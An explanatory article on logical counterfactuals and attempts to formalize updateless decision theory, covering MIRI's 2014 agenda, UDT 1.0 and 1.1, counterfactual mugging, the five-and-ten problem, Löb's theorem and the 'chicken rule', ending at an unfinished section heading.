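# Logical counterfactuals and the attempt to formalize updateless decision theory

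## The questions MIRI asked in 2014 and the ideas needed to state them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. The basic method is to work out what would happen if the agent took each available action, then pick the action with the best expected result. This method relies on *counterfactuals*, statements about what would happen if something false were true, because the agent will take only one of the actions it compares. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't need a theory of such statements, but it is much less clear what they mean when the agent is a computer program.

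When a deterministic program runs in a deterministic world, its code and surroundings fix its action as firmly as arithmetic fixes the product of 17 and 23. If the program will press the left of two buttons, asking what would happen if it pressed the right one means supposing that a fixed computation returns a value it does not return, and no consistent world fits that description. A counterfactual whose supposition contradicts logic or mathematics is called a *logical counterfactual*, or a "counterpossible" in philosophy. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has agents choose by evaluating such counterfactuals, so the theory is incomplete until someone settles how to evaluate them.

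### The two problems in the agenda

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a technical agenda on making advanced AI systems safe. It lists problems that Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could work on before such systems existed, and two of these concern counterfactuals. The first, "Theory of Counterfactuals", is the question of what theory of counterfactual reasoning would yield a procedure that always finds the best action available to a given agent with given preferences in a given environment. The second, "Logical Counterfactuals", is narrower. If a deterministic decision procedure selected a different action from the one it really selects, what would that imply about the outputs of other algorithms,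 and can anyone formalize the answer satisfactorily? Soares and Fallenstein expected the general theory to need an answer to this narrower question.

Other algorithms matter because an agent's surroundings may contain copies of the agent, or people and programs that predict it. If the agent's program returned something else, a perfect copy would presumably return something else too. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether a program still counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time. They were more interested in definitions than in working software, because they wanted to know what a good decision is before anyone trusted a practical system to approximate one.

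A companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), gave the longer argument and tried two ways of formalizing UDT. One represents the world as a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm. The other has the agent search for formal proofs about the results of its possible choices. Soares and Fallenstein judged the proof-based version more complete but still unsatisfactory, and concluded that no fully satisfactory formalization of logical counterfactuals existed. They were not certain that one could exist. They allowed that it might not be meaningful to ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by returning a different output, or what else would change as a result.

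People often associate this work with a small puzzle called the five-and-ten problem. An agent offered a choice between $5 and $10 takes the $5 because it has proved a misleading statement about what taking the $10 would bring. The puzzle came out of forum discussion before 2014, and MIRI's problem statements do not use its name. The agenda's discussion of decision theory does not include the puzzle. The companion paper describes a close relative without calling it five-and-ten, in which a program always returns "Low" and one can prove anything about its other options. MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced a related technical report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, uses the phrase "spurious proofs". The forum's wiki most clearly identifies the puzzle with the research problem. Its entry *5-and-10*, which Mateusz Bagiński last edited in March 2026, introduces the puzzle as the question of how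 to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers already had two well-developed accounts of "what would happen if". Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, where utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The agent treats "I take this action" as news and estimates how good the world is likely to be, given that news.

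*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs gives one precise version. The agent represents its situation as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, it cuts the arrows that lead into the node for its action, sets the node to that action, and lets the change spread along the arrows that lead out. Everything upstream of the action, and everything causally unconnected with it, stays as it was.

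The two theories come apart when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects, without communicating, and each cares only about its own payoff. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that follows CDT reasons that its action has no causal effect on the copy's, so it uses the same probability *p* that the copy cooperates when it evaluates each option. Its expected payoff is 2*p* if it cooperates and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 if it defects. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so the agent defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

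An agent that follows EDT and knows it faces a copy of itself conditions on its own action, which the copy will match. It cooperates because its payoff is 2 given that it cooperates and 1 given that it defects. If the opponent is an imperfect copy that matches the agent's action with probability *q*, the conditional expected payoff is 2*q* for cooperating and 3 − 2*q* for defecting, so the agent still cooperates whenever *q* is above 75%.

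Many decision theorists think defection is rational even here, because the agent does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that someone who could rewrite one agent's code after the copying, while leaving the other's alone, should make it defect. But they argued that someone writing the code of an agent that will meet its own copy should not write CDT, and they considered this the relevant position for a designer. They thought the causal calculation goes wrong by including an impossible case, in which one of two identical programs cooperates and the other defects. The programs' outputs are logically linked even though the programs have no causal link.

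One problem with EDT is that it evaluates actions using conditional probabilities, which are undefined when the condition has probability zero. Given a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world, every action the agent will not take has probability zero, so EDT cannot evaluate those actions. Adding a little randomness does not help much. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the good one only if cosmic rays had scrambled its circuits. Conditional on taking the good action, the agent has probably been damaged and ought to pay for a reset, so the good action looks bad. Conditioning on the action brings in information about what might have caused it, which has no bearing on what the action would achieve.

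They also constructed a case in which this habit costs money. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, sends it a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. On receiving the message, an EDT program calculates that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Before any message arrives, a program that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

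### Choosing a policy, and choosing for every copy

UDT combines two changes to this picture. One is to choose a *policy*, a mapping from every possible observation to an action, without first updating on what the agent has observed. Soares and Fallenstein motivated this change with a second blackmail story, in which CDT does badly. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a trading program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a program that follows CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus. A program that compares whole policies calculates that "refuse if blackmailed" leads to no blackmail and no loss, so it adopts that policy and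 keeps to it even if the virus is released.

The rationale for sticking to the policy at that point is that the researcher predicts what the program does *on seeing the virus*, so the program's response to that observation has effects in worlds where the observation never occurs. Sticking to the policy can still look perverse, since the program is ignoring what it knows. Outside computing, the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for deciding by global policies, and in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's.

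Policy selection alone does not account for copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein altered the story so that the researcher predicts the program from a stolen copy of its original source code. The program can modify itself after the theft, and would prefer to be the sort of program that refuses. But by causal reasoning, nothing it does now can affect what the researcher computes from the old code, so it sees no benefit in changing. The researcher foresees this too and goes ahead. The same pattern appears in the prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before someone copies it will rewrite itself to cooperate, since that raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If it is offered the same rewrite after the copying, it declines, because it now regards its twin's decision as independent of its own.

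A UDT agent treats its choice as fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, rather than the movement of one body. Dai described a program with source code S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. Any program that calls S on X as a subroutine will then receive Y. Dai called these the computational consequences of the choice. The wider class of logical consequences includes implications for programs that never call S, such as a different subroutine that always agrees with S, agrees with it on some inputs, or returns only the first bit of its output. The physical universe counts as another program in which S is embedded. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent compares "this algorithm returns *cooperate*", which gives both players 2, with "this algorithm returns *defect*", which gives both 1.

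### UDT 1.0, UDT 1.1 and two test cases

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, looks for the best response to one observation at a time. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, wrote it compactly:

```
π*(o) = argmax over a in A_o of  E_p( u | π*(o) = a )
```

Here `o` is the observation the agent has just made, `A_o` is the set of actions available after that observation, `u` is utility, and `π*` is the policy the agent actually follows. `E_p` is the expected value under the prior `p`, the agent's beliefs from before the observation. For each available action, the agent supposes that it responds to `o` with that action and computes expected utility using the prior. It then takes the action with the highest value. The observation determines which response the agent is choosing, but the agent never uses it to rule out worlds in which it would have seen something else.

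The standard example of what this changes is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In the version that Demski and colleagues use, Omega, a perfect predictor of the agent, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules when the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the $10.

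An agent that updates on the observation knows it is in the heads world, where paying costs $10 and brings nothing back. Both EDT and CDT, as usually applied, lead it to refuse. UDT 1.0 uses the prior, under which heads and tails each have probability one half:

- pay on heads: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45
- refuse on heads: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

An updateless agent pays. In Nesov's original version, the amounts were $100 and $10,000, the coin's sides were swapped, and an agent that pays gained $4,950 on average. Dai modelled the problem as a short program and noted that the prediction need not be perfect. Paying only has to make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. With $10 and $100 at stake, an increase of more than ten percentage points is enough.

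Nesov left open whether paying is rational, since the agent hands over real money for the sake of a coin toss result that did not occur. The main argument for paying is that the same agent, asked early enough, would have wanted to commit to it. *Updateless decision theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai and Nesov published, explains when this holds. An EDT agent asked before it learns the result of the toss agrees to pay, provided it regards its decision as correlated with Omega's prediction. A CDT agent agrees only if it can commit before Omega has taken the copy or scan on which the prediction rests, because afterwards it sees the prediction as beyond its influence. Both refuse after hearing "heads", although the entry adds that an EDT or CDT agent may decide to pay if it gives some probability to being the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction.

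UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself, a flaw Dai noticed in 2010. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that presses either a red or a green button, has its memory of the press erased, is told that this is now the second round, and presses again. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. The agent knows these payoffs in both rounds.

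The agent should press green twice. But UDT 1.0 optimizes its response in each round separately, and the best response in one round depends on what the agent expects of itself in the other. Suppose it gives probability *g* to pressing green in the other round, and this estimate does not change with the press it is now considering. Pressing green is then worth 10*g* dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *g*), so red is worth more if *g* is below one third. If that holds in both rounds, the agent will press red twice and earn $5, and changing either response alone will not look like an improvement. The failure depends on the agent's prior and on the two rounds looking different to it. If they looked identical, a single choice would cover both and the agent would press green.

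Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, optimizes the whole policy at once:

```
π* = argmax over π in Π of  E_p( u | π* = π )
```

`Π` is the set of all available policies. In the button problem it has four members: green–green, worth $10; red–red, worth $5; and two mixed policies worth nothing. The agent selects green–green, then looks up the action for its current round. Choosing a whole policy can take a lot of computation, since two actions and twenty possible observations give more than a million policies. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible for a powerful agent to settle every response in a single calculation, because a realistic agent has to do new thinking as situations arise. They therefore continue to consider UDT 1.0 and look for conditions under which it avoids coordination failures.

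### What the formulas leave unspecified

Both formulas are short because they take a lot as given. According to McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, specifying a UDT 1.0 agent requires a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a list of programs the agent cares about, the possible execution histories of each program, a utility function U over combinations of those histories, and a function M. For each input X, output Y and combination of histories E, M gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. The expected utility of Y is then the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all E. For UDT 1.1, M takes a whole input-output mapping in place of X and Y.

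All the difficulty of logical counterfactuals is in M. Dai called it a "mathematical intuition" and said it was a placeholder, since how to handle mathematical uncertainty was an open problem. McAllister requires the probabilities to be nonnegative and to sum to one for each input and output. This does not determine which histories should be likely if we suppose that a program returns something it does not actually return.

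*Understanding Trust* uses a conditional expectation where McAllister has M, a substantive choice that makes UDT resemble EDT without updating on observations. LessWrong's entry describes Dai's approach in those terms, whereas other researchers have wanted something closer to CDT's intervention on a graph. Conditioning also inherits EDT's problem that expectations conditional on events of probability zero are undefined. Demski and colleagues avoid this by reading "my policy on this observation is *a*" as a sentence in the agent's own internal language. If the agent does not yet know the details of its policy, the sentence is neither a contradiction nor a tautology to it, and can have a probability strictly between zero and one. But an agent able to predict itself completely would still face the undefined cases.

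An updateless theory must also specify the prior, which matters a great deal because later observations don't correct it in the usual way. Commenters on Nesov's post soon saw this and invented a second being, No-mega, who gives money to agents that *would have refused* Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *r* and Omega otherwise, and No-mega's reward is $100. A payer expects 45(1 − *r*) dollars and a refuser expects 100*r*, so paying is the better policy only if *r* is below 9/29, or about 31%. One commenter replied that an agent who actually meets Omega has no reason to think No-mega is around. Another objected that this reply uses the updating that UDT forbids. The formula does not determine what *r* should be, or whether the prior should be ignorant only of things like coin tosses or also of mathematical facts.

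Soares and Fallenstein explicitly assumed that the sets of actions and observations were given. A physical machine's options may not be as plain as those in a problem about buttons, and they cited an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell as a warning. A genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers. No designer would have listed "receive radio signals" among that system's possible actions. Most later work on logical counterfactuals also takes the two sets as given and concentrates on the conditional.

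### Proofs and probabilities about programs

To fill in that conditional, an agent needs a way to reason about what programs do, including its own. One tradition uses formal proof and another uses probability.

The usual setting for proofs is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA can be used to reason about agents because one can encode a program, its input and each step of its run as numbers, so that "program A returns 5" becomes a statement of arithmetic. If a program halts and returns 5, PA can prove that it does by tracing the run step by step. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor refute, including some about programs that never halt.

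A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and a computer can check whether a given string is a valid proof. An agent can therefore run a *proof search*, going through all strings in order of length until it finds a proof of something useful, such as "if my program returns *refuse*, the outcome is a loss of zero". An unlimited search will eventually find a proof if one exists but will otherwise run forever, so a working agent has to stop at some maximum length. Soares and Fallenstein instead allowed their idealized agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a computation ever finishes. They thought this forgivable in a definition of the best choice, since nobody has to run a definition. The order of the search can also matter, because an agent that acts on the first suitable proof may act differently if it finds another one first.

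*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, affects agents that search for proofs about themselves. Write □P for "PA proves P". The theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. So PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences it can prove anyway, although someone who trusts PA might expect it to prove this for every sentence. The argument uses a self-referring sentence L, constructed so that PA proves L equivalent to □L → P. PA proves that if L is provable, then so is □L, and hence so is P, which gives □L → □P. Combined with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, therefore also □L, and therefore P. The theorem matters in practice for an agent that acts on proofs because the agent's own code can make a conditional of the form □P → P true. The LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* identifies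 one in the five-and-ten problem: if the agent can prove that it will take the $5, then it will take the $5.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the reasoner has not worked out. Soares and Fallenstein explained it with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can represent doubt about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that reasoners see all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so a reasoner who knows the machine must also know the chute. A real reasoner may have the full blueprint and still be unsure of the chute because the machine is too complicated to trace. A program that has its own source code but is uncertain what it will output is in the same position. If it can sensibly assign each possible output a nonzero probability, it can condition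 on each one.

Assigning such probabilities is hard. A reasoner that respected every logical implication would already know all the answers, so a limited one has to consider assignments of truth values that look consistent so far, and drop each one when it finds a contradiction. It also needs starting probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein reported that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive prior over logical sentences in 2013, but that Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in the same year that no computable procedure can approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein also found the alternatives available at the time unsatisfactory. Logical inductors, algorithms whose probabilities for logical sentences improve over time, came two years after the agenda. It was also unclear whether using probabilities would avoid Löb's theorem. According to the agenda, many of the same obstacles reappear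 in early probabilistic logics, whereas Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

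## The view that a counterfactual is a provable implication, and the five-and-ten problem

The earliest attempts to fill in UDT's missing conditional used ordinary logic. An agent that has the source code of the world, including its own, can look for proofs of sentences such as "if my program returns *a*, the world program returns *u*". It can then treat each sentence it proves as an answer to what would happen if it did *a*. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described a simple agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010).

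Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in decision theory. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the first box alone. The agent then takes either the second box by itself (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Written as a program, with a perfect predictor, the problem looks like this:

```
world():
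    first  = 1000
    second = 1000000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
    return second if agent() = 1, otherwise first + second
```

The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form `agent() = a → world() = u`. When the search ends, it returns the *a* paired with the largest *u* it found. It will find that action 1 implies $1,000,000 and that action 2 implies $1,000, because both sentences follow from the code of `world()` whatever `agent()` contains. So it takes only the second box and gets the million. A CDT agent would take both boxes, reasoning that its action can't change what is already in them, and would get $1,000.

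The arrow here is the *material implication* of elementary logic, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so any implication with a false left side is true. Since the agent returns 1, the sentence "action 2 implies a trillion dollars" is true, and so is "action 2 implies zero dollars". The method works only if the agent can't prove sentences like these.

Slepnev argued that the agent can't prove two different values for the same action. Suppose it could do so for action 2. It could then prove that it does not take action 2, and from this that action 2 implies any sum, including more than a million. It would take action 2 to get the larger sum, which would make the proved sentence false. If the proof system proves only truths and the search is long enough, this can't happen, and each action has exactly one provable consequence. So the agent never finds out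 that its other options are contradictory, even though it has complete knowledge of its own code.

### Finding the copies

This approach also handles copies of the agent, which Soares and Fallenstein treat as a central difficulty. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, rewrote Newcomb's problem so that the predictor runs `agent2()`, a program that always returns the same output as `agent()` but may look nothing like it. Anyone who searches the world's code for calls to `agent()` will miss the prediction and conclude that the agent controls only which boxes it takes. An agent that can prove `agent2() = agent()` reaches the same two implications as before, without being told where its copies are.

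Nesov thought it would do harm to tell the agent where its action enters the world program. In Newcomb's problem, one can write the world as a function of an explicit parameter, `action`, while `agent2()` still computes the prediction. This does not change the problem, but the notation makes it look as though only the parameter varies. An agent that assumed this would keep the prediction fixed and take both boxes. Nesov preferred to give the agent a world program with no parameters and have it work out every dependence by proof.

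On this view, a copy in another programming language counts as a copy if the agent can prove that the outputs match. A program that behaves the same way only 98% of the time is harder to handle, because the agent can't infer anything about that program's output from its own unless it can prove that the two agree in the case at hand.

### How an agent proves its way to the $5

The trouble appears in a much easier problem than Newcomb's. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environment, present it with two short programs. The agent `A` can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and the universe `U` returns the value of the note it takes:

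```
A():
    spend a long time looking for a proof of some sentence
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        with x and y taken from 0, 5 and 10
    if a proof turns up in which x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. That looks safe, because the $5 is not better. But given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. The argument concerns this sentence, called P here:

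```
P:   (A() = 5 → U() = 5)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = 0)
```

The second half of P is misleading, since the universe pays $10 to anyone who takes the $10. In the derivation below, □P again means that PA proves P.

1. Suppose □P.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof in which *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so the agent returns 5. (If it meets some other proof with *x* > *y* first, it also returns 5.)
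3. Because A() = 5, the code of the universe gives U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Because A() = 5, the statement A() = 10 is false. An implication with a false left side is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if □P, then P. Steps 2 to 4 only trace the two programs, which PA can do too, so PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

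Löb's theorem turns the supposition in the first step into a fact. Without it, the argument would show only that P would be true if it were provable, which is harmless. Because the agent's search is finite, □P has to mean "PA proves P within the search limit", and step 6 needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. The result therefore requires a long search, and an agent that stopped searching early would take the $10.

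Every sentence the agent proves is true. PA also proves the sensible sentence, in which $5 leads to 5 and $10 leads to 10, directly from the code of the universe. Together with P, it implies that the agent does not take the $10, which is correct. The sensible sentence has no effect on this agent because only a proof in favour of the $5 can make it depart from its default. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like that of P a "spurious proof", and use "spurious counterfactual" for the same problem in agents that don't reason by proof. They point out that more thought will not correct the error, because the agent's belief about the $10 stops it from taking the $10, and the belief remains true as long as it doesn't.

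A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post had already described a version of this danger. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but an agent becomes convinced that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent takes action 2, and both beliefs turn out to be true. Penalizing an agent's reasoning module for false statements is therefore not enough, because a module that produces only true ones can still lead the agent to the worse action.

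Not every proof-based agent is at risk. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, traces the failure to the comparison between actions. A "satisficer" takes any action that it can prove will reach some fixed standard, such as a payoff of at least 7. It relies on a single implication about the action it takes, so the left side is true and the implication isn't vacuous. A maximizer that proves one value for each action and compares them also relies on implications about actions it doesn't take, which can be vacuous because their left sides are false.

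Fallenstein argued that the problem remains even though realistic agents can seldom prove which action is best, because a more modest design has the same flaw. This design, the "meliorizer", keeps a fallback option and abandons it only for something provably better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback.

### Search order and the length of proofs

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent treats its two actions differently. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both actions lead to, then take the better action. What it does depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the sensible sentence has a very short proof. But a spurious proof can also be short. Replacing the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse lengthens the sensible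 proof, which has to work through the program, but barely lengthens the spurious one, which can avoid doing so.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out what an agent has to know about its own search for the failure to occur. The agent settles on the first payoff it can prove for each action. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA proves that it does not take the $10, and so proves that taking the $10 yields 0. If the agent finds this proof before the proof that taking the $10 yields 10, it records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent does take it. When PA can prove this implication, it follows by Löb's theorem that PA proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent therefore takes it.

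The weak point is the step from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it first". This step can be carried out in PA only with enough information about the order of the search. It can't always be available, because a parallel argument would then prove that the agent takes the $10, making PA inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concluded that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for a proof-searching agent.

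Slepnev's 2010 agent has some protection against misleading implications because it collects every proof up to its limit before choosing. If it could prove that the $10 yields nothing, a slightly longer proof would show that the $10 yields a fortune, and the agent would take the $10. This works only if the longer proof also fits within the limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) called the limit a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone. Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still has to stop somewhere and may stop at a misleading implication.

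The following year Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, constructed an agent that receives its proofs from elsewhere. The post credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten UDT. A function `Q` supplies a proof, and the agent acts on it only after checking that it is valid:

```
U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) = 1, otherwise 10

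A(p):
    if p is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        A(Q()) = a → U() = u   and   A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u
    then return a
    otherwise decide in some other way
```

The agent thus requires a proof that *a* yields *u* and that no other action yields more. `Q` searches all possible proofs for one of a particular sentence, which states that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If that sentence is provable, `Q` will find a proof, the agent will take action 1, and the universe will return 5. The first half of the sentence is then true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent takes no other action. PA can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable. `Q` therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

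Nesov commented that `Q` differs from an honest proof search only in that it ignores natural arguments and accepts only the spurious one. Checking each proof does not prevent the failure, because each proof is valid. The failure can also occur without a malicious search. Suppose the universe performs a long, pointless computation before it returns the 10. This lengthens the natural proof that the other action is better, but hardly affects the spurious proof, which does not require evaluating that branch of the program. A designer who sensibly had the agent start with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs could cause the failure by accident. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent might choose correctly for a spurious reason, and its success would not be evidence that it reasons well.

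People often respond that a real agent can never be sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent 95% certain of being in a five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole spurious argument on the assumption that it is in one. Slepnev raised a different difficulty in the discussion of the 2012 post. Suppose the agent has a small chance of slipping, meaning that it acts at random, and it learns about each action from its slips. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction also involves a run of the agent's program. If both runs slip together, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copy is. If they slip independently, the agent can't learn from one run's slip what the other would do, and it still faces the original question about logic.

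### Playing chicken with the universe

The main repair is a rule Nesov worked out in 2011. Before comparing actions, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will *not* take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. The rule's name, "playing chicken with the universe", refers to the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses.

Slepnev's 2011 post built the rule into a complete agent. Both the agent and the world can consult a halting oracle. The agent uses it only to learn whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a given sentence, so it needs no limit on the length of proofs. It has three steps:

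```
1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u.
   If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.
```

In the five-and-ten problem, S proves from the code of the universe that taking the $10 yields 10. If S also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. Step 1 would then make the agent take the $10, so S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it cannot prove that taking the $10 yields 0 or any other wrong value, and the agent takes the $10.

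The rule breaks Benson-Tilsen's derivation where it uses Löb's theorem, which requires PA to prove that if PA proves the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5. Under the rule, a proof that the agent takes the $5 would also prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the agent would then take the $10, so the conditional that Löb's theorem requires is no longer available. S can't prove that the agent takes the $10 either, because that would rule out the $5 and trigger step 1 again. Predicting what the agent will do requires assuming that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself.

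Slepnev used the same reasoning to show that the agent takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem, and that the proof also works for a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. If S proves that one action is best, the agent always takes it. This gives "optimal" a clear meaning for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. If S proves no payoff for some action, the agent gives up. Such worlds often arise when the players in a game have different positions or payoffs, and Slepnev was unwilling to call any extension of the agent optimal in them.

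Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, explained the rule as an instance of the diagonal method, an old technique in logic. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, because one could write a program that runs the decider on itself and does the opposite of what the decider predicts. An agent can likewise run any program that predicts its action and then act differently. In step 1 the predictor is the agent's own proof system. The step removes only unconditional predictions of what the agent will do. Conditional predictions, such as "if I cooperate, so does the other player", can remain provable, and the agent needs them to decide.

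Nesov also gave a version that doesn't need the oracle. Suppose the sensible proofs in Newcomb's problem have length at most *L*, and the agent tries proofs in order of length. If a false value for some action also had a proof no longer than *L*, combining it with the sensible proof would show, in little more than 2*L*, that the agent doesn't take that action. So the agent first searches far enough to cover every proof of that combined length, and contradicts any prediction of its action that it finds. If the proof system is sound, the agent will find none, so no spurious value has a proof short enough to come before the sensible ones.

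The designer has to know *L* in advance, so *L* is another form of Slepnev's "magic constant". A commenter also noticed that the length of the search is part of the agent's code, so a longer search could make proofs about the agent longer, which would require an even longer search. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, where the sensible proofs don't involve the agent's internals.

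### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen raised several objections to the rule. It works by having the agent sabotage its knowledge of itself. An agent that can rewrite itself might delete the rule, and nobody had shown whether it would. The rule also has no obvious counterpart for agents that reason with probabilities. The nearest equivalent, immediately taking any action that has probability zero, may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

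Benson-Tilsen proved, however, that a simple class of agents needs something like the chicken rule. These agents have an oracle, know the order in which they test possible payoffs, and settle on the first one they can prove for each action. The only search order that guarantees the best result in every such problem starts, for every action, with a value at least as high as any payoff the universe could return. If an agent using this order could prove it wouldn't take some action, it would assign that action this value, much as the chicken rule would make it take the action. Benson-Tilsen took the result as a small piece of evidence that agents who see all the logical consequences of their beliefs may have to cripple their self-knowledge. Reasoning under logical uncertainty might avoid this.

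Another objection is that the rule checks only for proofs about the action, while the agent might prove something closely tied to it. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and never pictures any other. If someone can prove from a brain scan that it will picture a 5, then supposing that it chooses the 10 implies that it pictures both, which is a contradiction. The version with an oracle avoids this problem, because if S could prove that the agent pictures a 5, it could also prove that the agent doesn't choose the 10, and step 1 would apply. The objection has more force against agents with limited searches, which might find the first proof and run out of time before finding the second.

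A more serious drawback concerns what the agent believes about the actions it rejects. In a variant of the problem, the $5 note is still worth 5, but the other option pays 10 if PA can't prove that the agent refuses it, and nothing if PA can. PA proves only truths, so an agent that took the second option would get 10, but Slepnev's agent takes the $5 note.

The reason is another use of Löb's theorem. Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes the second option, PA proves that it doesn't", and suppose PA proves C. Then PA also proves that the second option yields nothing. The agent could take that option only if step 1 forced it to, which requires a proof that it wouldn't, or if the option won the comparison in step 3, which requires a proof that it yields at least 5. In the second case, the proofs that the option yields nothing and that it yields at least 5 together imply that the agent doesn't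 take it. Either way, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the option, so C follows from its own provability. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA proves that the agent takes the second option only if the chicken rule has gone off, so the payoff it proves for that option is the payoff when the rule has gone off. In Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic ray example, the agent likewise judges a good action by the malfunction that would have caused it. The altered problem is contrived, since its payoffs depend on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. But it shows that the chicken rule can keep the agent's implications consistent and still leave it with the wrong one.

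### Whether material implication is to blame

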